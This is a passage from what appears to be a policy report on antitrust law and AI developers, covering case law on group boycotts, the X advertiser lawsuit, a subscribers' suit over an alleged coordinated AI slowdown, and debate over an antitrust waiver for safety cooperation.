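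Members did not improve faster, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox conclude that without explicit penalties, a scheme like this attracts companies that want the good name without doing the work. Since companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between members and non-members. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this and found that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16%.

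The same two researchers got a much more favourable result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced them by more than two-thirds at members' plants. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary scheme without penalties might persuade AI developers to prevent the theft of their models, which would hurt them directly, but do less to prevent harm to outsiders.

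### Which of INPO's conditions AI meets

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Yes | Partly |
| Everyone belongs | Yes | No |
| Members hardly compete | Yes, when INPO began | No |
| Inspectors have good access | Yes | Partly, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Peers see each other's ratings | Yes | No |
| Insurance depends on membership | Yes | No |
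| A regulator can step in | Yes, and it can shut a plant | Partly, mostly through fines and lawsuits |

None of these conditions fully holds for AI developers. The attack on Hugging Face led to investigations and demands for regulation that affected several companies, so developers have some reason to worry about each other's failures. But they can also profit from a rival's failure. When customers left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. By contrast, a nuclear operator in 1980 usually had a local monopoly, so it could not win customers from a utility whose reactor had failed.

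Another weakness is that no insurer or regulator requires developers to join the Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority. Cloud companies could require every developer they serve to join, but they would have to be willing to turn away customers in which they own shares.

Private ratings like INPO's can pressure chief executives and guide insurers, and they encourage operators to be frank with inspectors. But they would not help a researcher decide whether to accept a job, or a business choose a supplier, because neither would see them.

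The US nuclear industry also shares liability for large accidents, an arrangement the AI industry lacks. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at any US reactor causes more damage than that reactor's liability insurance covers, every reactor owner must help pay, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives operators a direct interest in the safety of plants they don't own. A similar pool for AI would make Google help pay when a Meta model caused a disaster. Creating one would probably take a law, since the most careful developers would have little reason to volunteer to cover the least careful.

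## When antitrust law forbids a joint refusal

Developers that agree to cut off a competitor they consider unsafe would probably break antitrust law in the United States and the European Union, even if they are right about the competitor. A developer that refuses on its own takes much less legal risk, and competitors can usually complain to a regulator together. The law is less settled on whether customers may agree to leave a supplier, which is the issue in a lawsuit that the social network X has brought against its former advertisers.

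### Refusing alone

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the government prosecuted a soap maker that refused to supply dealers who undercut its suggested prices. The Supreme Court sided with the company, holding that a business that isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly may choose its own trading partners and may announce in advance when it will refuse to deal. Anthropic could therefore publish a list of safety conditions and drop any customer that failed to meet them.

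Companies with monopoly power have less freedom to refuse to deal, as *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985) shows. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It then ended the joint pass and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the jury could conclude that Aspen Skiing had given up profitable sales to weaken a smaller rival.

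The Court later described that case as being at or near the outer boundary of liability. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it rejected a claim that Verizon had given rival phone companies poor access to its network. Verizon had sold that access only because telecommunications law required it.

A chip supplier as dominant as TSMC faces more legal risk under these rules than Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf. But TSMC doesn't train AI models, so a developer it refused to supply would struggle to show that TSMC was protecting a monopoly from competition. The case would be closer to Aspen if a dominant cloud company that trained its own models ended a profitable contract with a rival developer. The company could defend itself more easily if it had written down its safety criteria beforehand and applied them to every customer.

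The EU's leading case on refusals to supply is *Bronner* (1998). An Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home delivery network, the only one that covered the whole country. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company has to share such a facility only if refusal would eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, the refusal has no objective justification, and the company asking has no actual or potential substitute. The publisher lost because it could deliver by post or sell through shops and kiosks. Most inputs that AI developers buy also have substitutes.

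Ending an existing contract is riskier in the EU than turning away a new customer. The European Commission took that position in its 2009 enforcement guidance. Its August 2024 draft guidelines would go further and drop the *Bronner* test when a dominant company cuts off an existing customer.

EU courts are also wary of dominant companies that try to enforce safety themselves. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails and argued that those nails were dangerous. The EU's General Court ruled in 1991 that it is not a dominant company's role to eliminate products it considers unsafe on its own initiative, since Britain had authorities and laws for that purpose. A dominant supplier would probably do better to argue that a developer's conduct endangered the supplier's systems or exposed the supplier to liability.

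### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements between independent parties, so it does not cover companies that each decide separately to refuse, even if they know what the others are doing. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff must allege facts beyond parallel behaviour that suggest an agreement.

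An agreement need not be written or even spoken. Courts infer one from meetings, messages, and conduct that would have made no sense for a company acting alone. In the previous section's example, a company lost money by refusing to work with an unsafe developer unless enough others refused too. If several companies refused at once, a court might therefore take that as a sign they had coordinated.

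Toys "R" Us lost a case of this kind in 2000. The retailer wanted toy makers to stop selling their best products to discount warehouse clubs. No toy maker wanted to lose those sales while its competitors kept them, so the retailer assured each one that the others would go along. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had agreed among themselves, although they had mostly communicated through the retailer.

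A pledge that takes effect only when enough companies have signed would be much easier to prove, because the condition shows that each company's promise depends on the others'. Public statements are harder to classify. An executive may advocate industry-wide rules without agreeing to anything, but a statement that a company will cut off a rival if its competitors do the same resembles an offer. *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged joint slowdown, may test how courts distinguish advocacy from an offer.

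### How courts judge group boycotts

Courts condemn some agreements per se, without examining their purpose or effects. They judge most others by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, usually by proving that the participants have market power. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

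The dress designers in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) jointly refused to supply any shop that stocked cheap copies of their designs, in order to punish the manufacturers who made them. The Guild employed people to inspect shops and ran its own tribunals. Its members sold more than 60% of the more expensive dresses, and about 12,000 retailers had agreed to cooperate. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the Guild and would not consider evidence that the boycott was a reasonable response to copying. The Court reasoned that competitors could not set up a private system to punish copying even if every state had outlawed it. AI companies that jointly cut off a customer for distilling their models would face the same objection.

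The Court applied the same approach to a much smaller victim in *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959). Klor's sold radios, televisions and refrigerators in San Francisco, next door to a Broadway-Hale department store. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, it claimed that Broadway-Hale had conspired with 10 national manufacturers and their distributors. The defendants pointed out that hundreds of other dealers in the area sold the same brands. The trial court dismissed the case as a "purely private quarrel" that did not injure the public, according to Traum's *Antitrust Laws*. The Supreme Court reversed. According to Justia's summary, a boycott is not acceptable merely because its victim is so small that its destruction "makes little difference to the economy".

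*Klor's* seemed to threaten many ordinary business decisions, and the Court later limited it. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998; opinion on Leagle), it held that the per se rule does not apply to "a buyer's decision to buy from one seller rather than another", and that in boycott cases the rule covers only agreements between direct competitors. If a developer and its cloud supplier agreed to stop dealing with a third company, a court would therefore judge their agreement by the rule of reason.

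Antitrust law sometimes allows even competitors to exclude one of their own. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), about 100 office supply shops owned a wholesale cooperative that paid its members rebates. In 1978 it expelled a member, Pacific, without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the non-member price, but it lost rebates that had been worth about $10,000 that year. An appeals court held the expulsion illegal per se because Pacific had no chance to contest it.

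The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The opinion, which Justia reproduces, lists the features that earlier per se boycotts often had in common:

- The boycott cut off a supply, facility or market that the victim needed in order to compete.
- The companies taking part had a dominant position.
- They had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient or competitive.

A boycott can be illegal per se without having all three features. But courts should judge a cooperative's expulsion of a member by the rule of reason unless the cooperative has market power or controls something essential to competition. The Court also held that whether the target received a fair hearing does not affect whether a boycott or expulsion is illegal per se.

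Defendants can still lose quickly under the rule of reason. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. Nearly all the dental specialists around one town and about two-thirds of the dentists around another had joined. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule but found the agreement illegal without a detailed study of the market, because the dentists were withholding something their customers wanted and had no good competitive reason.

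The dentists also argued that state law forbade the insurers' way of reviewing X-rays. The Court answered that even if a practice is unlawful, competitors may not collude to prevent it. By the same reasoning, a developer's violation of California's SB 53 would not entitle its competitors to boycott it.

Worthy motives were no defence in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) either. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended people too poor to pay, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The old rates were $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, which many people agreed were too low to attract good lawyers. Within about two weeks, the city raised both to $35. The Supreme Court treated the boycott as price fixing and held it illegal per se, although better pay might well have improved the defence of the poor.

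### Can safety justify an agreement?

Participants in a boycott of an unsafe developer would naturally argue that unrestrained competition in AI is dangerous. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes that defence weak. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for a project. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court didn't dispute that bad engineering can kill people, but it held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only how an agreement affects competition, and that a defence can't rest on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. Because Congress had chosen competition, only Congress could make an exception.

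The engineers were restraining their own bids, whereas a safety boycott restrains another company. But its participants would likewise be arguing that the public is better off if a company competes less vigorously. They would do better to show how their agreement helps customers. Buyers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test that lets them compare models could improve competition.

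Private safety standards have survived antitrust challenges when companies remained free to ignore them. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer complained that the oil industry's standards body had taken years to certify its new pumping rod. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because oil companies could still buy uncertified rods. The institute had only given its opinion, and nobody had agreed to act on it.

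In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), the American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a heater, and its member gas companies wouldn't supply gas to customers who used unapproved appliances. Buyers therefore weren't free to choose the heater. Its manufacturer claimed that it was safer than approved heaters and that the association's tests were not objective. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer's group boycott claim to proceed. Cloud companies would risk a similar claim if they agreed to serve only AI developers that met a particular standard.

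Conflicts of interest can also make a standards body liable. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. An executive of the device's dominant manufacturer sat on the society's boiler committee and helped draft an inquiry about a newcomer's design. The committee's chairman sent a reply implying that the design was unsafe, and the dominant manufacturer's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for the damage. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same liability if its members' employees judged competitors' models, which is another reason to leave those decisions to independent evaluators.

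### Complaints to government and political boycotts

Antitrust law allows competitors to work together to persuade the government to act against a rival. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, and had misled the public by arranging for supposedly independent groups to publish their material. The Court ruled in 1961 that the antitrust laws did not apply to the campaign, despite the deception and the railroads' intent to harm their competitors. Later cases extended the protection to petitions to regulators and courts.

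The doctrine's sham exception covers people who use a government process to harm others and don't care about its result. Under *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), a lawsuit is a sham if no reasonable litigant could expect it to succeed and the plaintiff wants the burden of the process to hurt a competitor. A well-documented complaint that a developer broke its published safety framework should easily avoid this exception, even if the regulator takes no action, but a series of baseless complaints meant to overload a competitor with paperwork might fall within it. False statements are also riskier in a regulatory proceeding than in a campaign for new laws.

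Whether companies are immune from antitrust law when they lobby together depends on whom they lobby. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they won by 394 votes to 390. Many states routinely adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the association as part of the government. AI companies that lobbied a private standards body would therefore lack the immunity they have when they lobby a legislature.

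A boycott can also be illegal even if its purpose is to make the government act. The Washington lawyers argued that this purpose protected their boycott, but the Supreme Court answered that they were using an illegal restraint of trade to obtain a law that would raise their pay. Developers could jointly ask California to investigate a competitor, but they could not agree to deny the competitor computing power until the state investigated.

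The lawyers also relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which protects political boycotts. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white-owned businesses to demand the hiring of Black police officers and an end to segregation. The merchants won a judgment of about $1.25 million in the state courts, but the US Supreme Court overturned it and held that the First Amendment protected the boycott's nonviolent activities. When the Court ruled against the lawyers eight years later, it said *Claiborne Hardware* was different because the boycotters sought equal rights and had no special financial advantage to gain.

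QuitGPT's supporters are on the protected side of that distinction, because they are consumers making a political protest. Academics who boycott a laboratory's conferences probably are too. Rival developers are closer to the lawyers because, however sincere their concern, they would gain sales if a boycott weakened the target. Labour law separately protects employees who stop work together in a dispute with their own employer, but it does not clearly cover researchers at several companies who agree not to work for another one.

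### The advertisers' boycott of X

The closest recent test of a joint refusal over a company's conduct is X's lawsuit over an alleged advertiser boycott. Many large advertisers left Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and relaxed its content rules. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several companies, accusing them of organising a boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). GARM, which the federation ran, set standards to help advertisers avoid appearing beside harmful content. The companies replied that each had acted independently (Mekelburg, *Elon Musk's X loses case alleging advertiser boycott of its platform*).

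Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 without deciding whether the advertisers had acted together. A private plaintiff must show an antitrust injury, a loss caused by the harm to competition that makes the conduct illegal. Boyle found that X had shown only that its "customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", as quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented Tyson Foods.

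Longer extracts from the ruling appear in Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary strongly hostile to X. Boyle found no allegation that a competing social network had organised the boycott to take over X's business. She also rejected the idea that GARM had stood between X and its customers, because GARM didn't buy or resell advertising. It was a group of advertisers, so its decisions were in effect the customers' own. She refused to let X amend its complaint again.

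X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit and calls the boycott "unusually brazen" (MediaPost, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026). In August the Justice Department filed a brief that supports X and argues that Boyle got the injury analysis wrong (Koenig, *DOJ Backs X Corp.'s 5th Circ. Advertiser Boycott Appeal*, 2026). The advertisers responded in early November that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Perlman, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

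X has some good arguments. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, points out that the defendants in the engineers', dentists' and trial lawyers' cases harmed their trading partners, and that no competitor of those trading partners took part. But the government brought all three cases, and it doesn't have to prove antitrust injury. The cases are therefore clearer support for the claim that a boycott like this can be illegal than for the claim that its victim can sue.

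The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes a brief that supports neither side. The institute argues that Boyle confused X's right to sue with the merits of its claim. In its view, a court deciding whether X can sue should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether X's losses came from the reduction in competition. X can sue under that test because it alleges that a powerful group of buyers prevented it from competing for their business. X could still lose if it can't show that the boycott harmed competition.

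If Boyle's reasoning survives, an AI developer would find it hard to sue business customers who jointly stopped buying from it because of its safety record, provided that no competitor had organised them. The reasoning would protect rival developers much less, because they could be suspected of wanting to hurt a competitor. X could not raise that suspicion against Nestlé or Lego, which don't run social networks.

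GARM closed within days of the lawsuit, so the dismissal came too late to save it. *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (Holt, 2026) reports that the federation settled with X on 29 July 2026, four months after the dismissal. A small non-profit that coordinated a boycott of a rich AI developer could likewise run out of money for legal bills and close before a judge considered the case.

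The Federal Trade Commission has obtained orders against advertising agencies over related conduct. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018 on a common "Brand Safety Floor", which treated websites that carried misinformation as unsuitable for advertising. Agencies normally compete by offering advertisers better brand-safety tools, and the FTC argued that a shared standard let them avoid that competition. The orders forbid them to agree on common brand-safety standards or to restrict advertising on "biased and politically motivated criteria". Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order during their merger in September 2025, and Havas was the last of the six largest agencies to accept one, according to the FTC. A federal court has approved the orders against WPP, Publicis, Dentsu and Havas.

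The same theory could apply to AI laboratories, since they also compete on safety. If they agreed on a common set of tests and did no more, the FTC could say that they had shielded themselves from competing to be safer. But the orders are weak precedent, because no judge had to decide whether the theory was right. The ad agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, as Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* notes for the April group. The FTC was also concerned about political viewpoints, which an AI testing standard might not affect.

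Antitrust investigations can also include organisations that only rate others. The FTC's investigation of ad boycotts covered more than a dozen media and advertising groups, including the news rating company Ad Fontes Media, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026). An evaluator that publishes grades for AI developers would face less antitrust risk if it left every customer free to ignore the grades.

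### Agreements under EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is so likely to harm competition that the Commission need not prove any effects, similar to a per se offence. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The Court of Justice has ruled on a joint refusal to deal with an alleged lawbreaker. In 2007, three large Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech foreign exchange company that competed with them and needed the accounts to operate in Slovakia. The banks argued that Akcenta lacked the required Slovak licence. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the Court found that this made no difference to whether their agreement broke competition law. Public authorities were responsible for enforcing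 the law, and the banks had not complained to any of them about Akcenta before acting against it. Laboratories that jointly cut off a competitor for violating the EU AI Act would be in much the same position.

EU law does allow exemptions that US law lacks. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
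2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
4. Companies can still compete in a substantial part of the market.

Safer models could count as progress that benefits consumers. The third condition is the hardest for a boycott to meet, because the Commission could ask why the companies didn't report the developer or publish their test results instead. A common testing standard is more likely to be allowed. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors are favourable to standards that anyone can help to write, that companies are free not to adopt, and that give everyone fair access to the result.

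Safety cooperation can also conceal a cartel. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, though all three were able to do so. The companies had held technical meetings on a system that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. For more than five years, they colluded on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could drive between refills. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

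The Commission accepted the carmakers' work on a standard filler for the tanks, on quality standards for AdBlue and on software to control the dose. AI developers could similarly share methods for detecting dangerous capabilities or agree on a minimum set of tests. But they would repeat the carmakers' offence if they agreed not to test for longer than three months.

### Five arrangements ranked by risk

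The ranking assumes that no participant is dominant and that no law grants an exemption.

| Arrangement | Risk in the US | Risk in the EU | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory ends a contract | Very low | Very low | Monopoly power, or a private understanding with others |
| Several report a rival to a regulator | Low | Low | False claims, or talks about cutting off supply |
| Several exchange incident data | Low to moderate | Moderate | Details of prices, release dates or unreleased models |
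| A standards body denies membership | Moderate | Moderate | Customers or suppliers that insist on membership |
| Two laboratories agree to cut off a third | High | High | Large market shares, or an input the target can't replace |

A laboratory that ends a contract alone can protect itself by recording its reasons before it discusses them with any competitor. If its executives first discuss the customer at an industry meeting, and a second laboratory ends its own contract with that customer a week later, both laboratories may have to convince a court that they decided separately.

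Laboratories that jointly report a rival to the government should limit their discussions to the complaint. Sending the complaint to a newspaper together is a little riskier. The railroads' publicity in Noerr was protected because they wanted new laws, while a joint campaign to make customers leave a competitor does not seek a government decision. Accurate criticism rarely restrains competition, but each laboratory could avoid the risk by speaking to the press separately.

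US courts judge exchanges of information by the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). A report on a new jailbreak helps every recipient make a safer product, but one that reveals when a competitor will release its next model could help them slow down together, even if no one proposed it. EU law is stricter, and in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for an infringement. An independent body could collect the reports and share them with commercial details removed. Each recipient would still have to decide on its own how to respond to a developer whose record looked bad.

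For a standards body, the main issue is what an excluded developer loses. Exclusion from the Frontier Model Forum would do a developer little harm, but exclusion from the planned Standards Authority could do far more if the large cloud companies agreed to serve only members. An effective sanction therefore has much the same features that *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* associates with per se boycotts, since a developer is badly hurt only if it loses something it needs and can't replace. The same problem would arise for clubs that share a valuable model, such as Project Glasswing, if the members agreed on whom to exclude.

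Two laboratories that agree to cut off a third have the weakest case. They might persuade a US court to apply the rule of reason if they had little market power and the target could easily switch to other models, but under those conditions the boycott would achieve little. If they lost, they would owe the target its legal fees and three times its damages, or $1.5 billion if it proved damages of $500 million. The target could collect the full award from either laboratory, which could not recover a share from the other under federal antitrust law. A laboratory that saw a 20% chance of having to pay the $1.5 billion would face an expected cost of $300 million, in addition to the business it gave up by refusing.

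## Legal routes to joint action and the dispute over an antitrust waiver

As of early December 2026, no US statute or official guidance clearly allows AI developers to jointly refuse to deal with a rival they consider unsafe. The companies that want legal protection mainly want to slow down together or share safety information. The statute reformers most often propose as a model protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, but it expressly excludes boycotts.

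### Guidance since 2024

For 24 years, companies could consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies promised not to challenge a collaboration whose participants held no more than 20% of each affected market. A similar promise covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. Leading AI developers would have struggled to qualify for either, and neither promise covered agreements that are illegal per se.

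The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They argued that the text no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The topics they suggested included "conditional dealing with competitors", according to the Justice Department. That could include a developer working only with rivals that meet its safety conditions. Felstead notes that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety collaboration between AI laboratories. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they appear not to have published a replacement since.

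### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate limits on development, and that other governments eventually join. The coordinated limits create the antitrust problem. In Holland & Knight's example, once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities at an agreed success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met agreed safety standards before developing it further or releasing it. Companies might also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

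The scope of the requested waiver is unclear. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei wrote in an essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver might not protect an agreement that came out of those conversations. But a footnote in the same essay mentions waivers for coordination itself, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Even a broad US waiver would leave the companies exposed to EU competition law.

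OpenAI saw less need for an antitrust waiver. Altman said the company did not have to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin its safety work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Three days after Amodei's essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this work to safety cooperation among airlines.

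Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory that had a concern. On 17 September he said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged slowdown reached a federal court in Northern California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The four plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and that slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that they say the coordination began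 in July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure that discourages any one of them from slowing down alone.

The plaintiffs' best argument, which follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case, is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They accept that development should slow for safety, but want each company to answer for its own conduct. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This concession is sensible because antitrust law protects such requests anyway.

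The companies can reply that praising an essay is not a promise to follow it. OpenAI can add that it began pausing work in July because of the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs must also prove a loss by showing that they would have received better models sooner.

These plaintiffs should find it easier than X did to show the kind of injury antitrust law requires, because they buy directly from the companies they accuse. A worse product at the same price is a typical antitrust harm.

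The court appears not to have ruled on the merits by early December. Nobody in the case is accused of cutting off a rival, so a ruling would affect boycotts only indirectly. If the court decided that public endorsements could amount to an agreement, it would become riskier for an executive to publicly urge competitors to drop an unsafe developer.

### The case for clearer protection

Felstead thinks most safety collaboration is probably legal already, and that courts would likely uphold joint testing and the exchange of incident reports under the rule of reason. He worries that companies will avoid lawful work because they can't be sure it's legal. Even if the Justice Department and the FTC approve of a project, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

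Suppose that exchanging safety information is worth $20 million to a developer. Its lawyers see a 5% chance that a court will find the exchange illegal and that customers will prove losses of $300 million. Trebling the damages makes the award $900 million, so the expected cost is 0.05 × $900 million = $45 million, and the developer stays out. If a law limited the award to actual losses, the expected cost would fall to $15 million and the exchange would be worthwhile. Even with trebled damages, official guidance that reduced the chance of losing to 2% would also make it worthwhile, by lowering the expected cost to $18 million.

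It is hard to tell how much useful work this fear has prevented. Felstead suggests the fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. But a company has good commercial reasons not to share an unreleased model with its main competitor, even if the law allows it.

The need for legal protection is clearer for a joint slowdown. If one developer stops alone, this mostly changes which developer leads. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that none could trust the others to follow, and that under current law their lawyers would have good reason to advise against a binding agreement. He wants a narrow antitrust exemption, with conditions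 that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

### The objections

Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". On this view, large companies would be asking for rules that newcomers can't afford to meet and for permission to agree among themselves. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a related accusation in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies and members of Congress also fear that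 a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

Two former antitrust officials consider an exemption unnecessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Kanter and Felstead both think ordinary safety collaboration is lawful, but they disagree about whether companies will take the risk without a written assurance.

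Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies let safety excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon ask for the same treatment for other social goals. The Chamber chose the specialists and published their answers without names, so these are informed opinions that may not represent the profession as a whole.

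| Argument | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|
| Fear of treble damages prevents lawful safety work (Felstead) | Sharing information |
| A developer that pauses alone achieves little (Felstead) | Slowing together |
| Rules combined with an exemption protect large companies (Ferguson, smaller companies) | Slowing together, with harm to rivals as a result |
| Existing law already covers dangerous products (Khan) | Whether companies need to act together at all |
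| Antitrust law already permits legitimate safety work (Kanter) | Sharing information |

None of these supporters of clearer protection asks for permission to cut off an unsafe developer. Exclusion appears only in the objections, as a possible effect of a waiver on smaller companies. Ferguson's argument would apply even more strongly to a waiver for boycotts, because the purpose of the agreement would be to exclude a competitor.

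### What each route would permit

Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. This is fair for information sharing but not for joint refusals.

| Route | Sharing safety information | Slowing together | Jointly refusing to deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Probably | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
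| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Yes, within a research venture | No | No |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Technical threats only | No | No |
| Banks and Schiff proposal | Some | Probably not | Probably not |
| Professional ethics code | Yes | Only if each member decides alone | Only if each member decides alone |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Yes | Uncertain | Only if each supplier sets its own terms |
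| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | If the government approves | If the government approves | Possible in principle |
| A duty in law | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | If the law requires it |

### Letters and guidance

A company that wants to know how the Justice Department would react to a plan can ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to challenge the plan, that it would challenge it, or that it declines to say. An answer can take months, although early in the Covid-19 pandemic the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days. A favourable letter states only the department's current intentions, so it doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

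A joint refusal is unlikely to get such a letter. The department recently backed X's appeal against the advertisers X accuses of a boycott, so it would probably not approve a boycott of an AI developer by its competitors. The companies would have a better chance if they proposed to share test results and let each recipient decide what to do with them.

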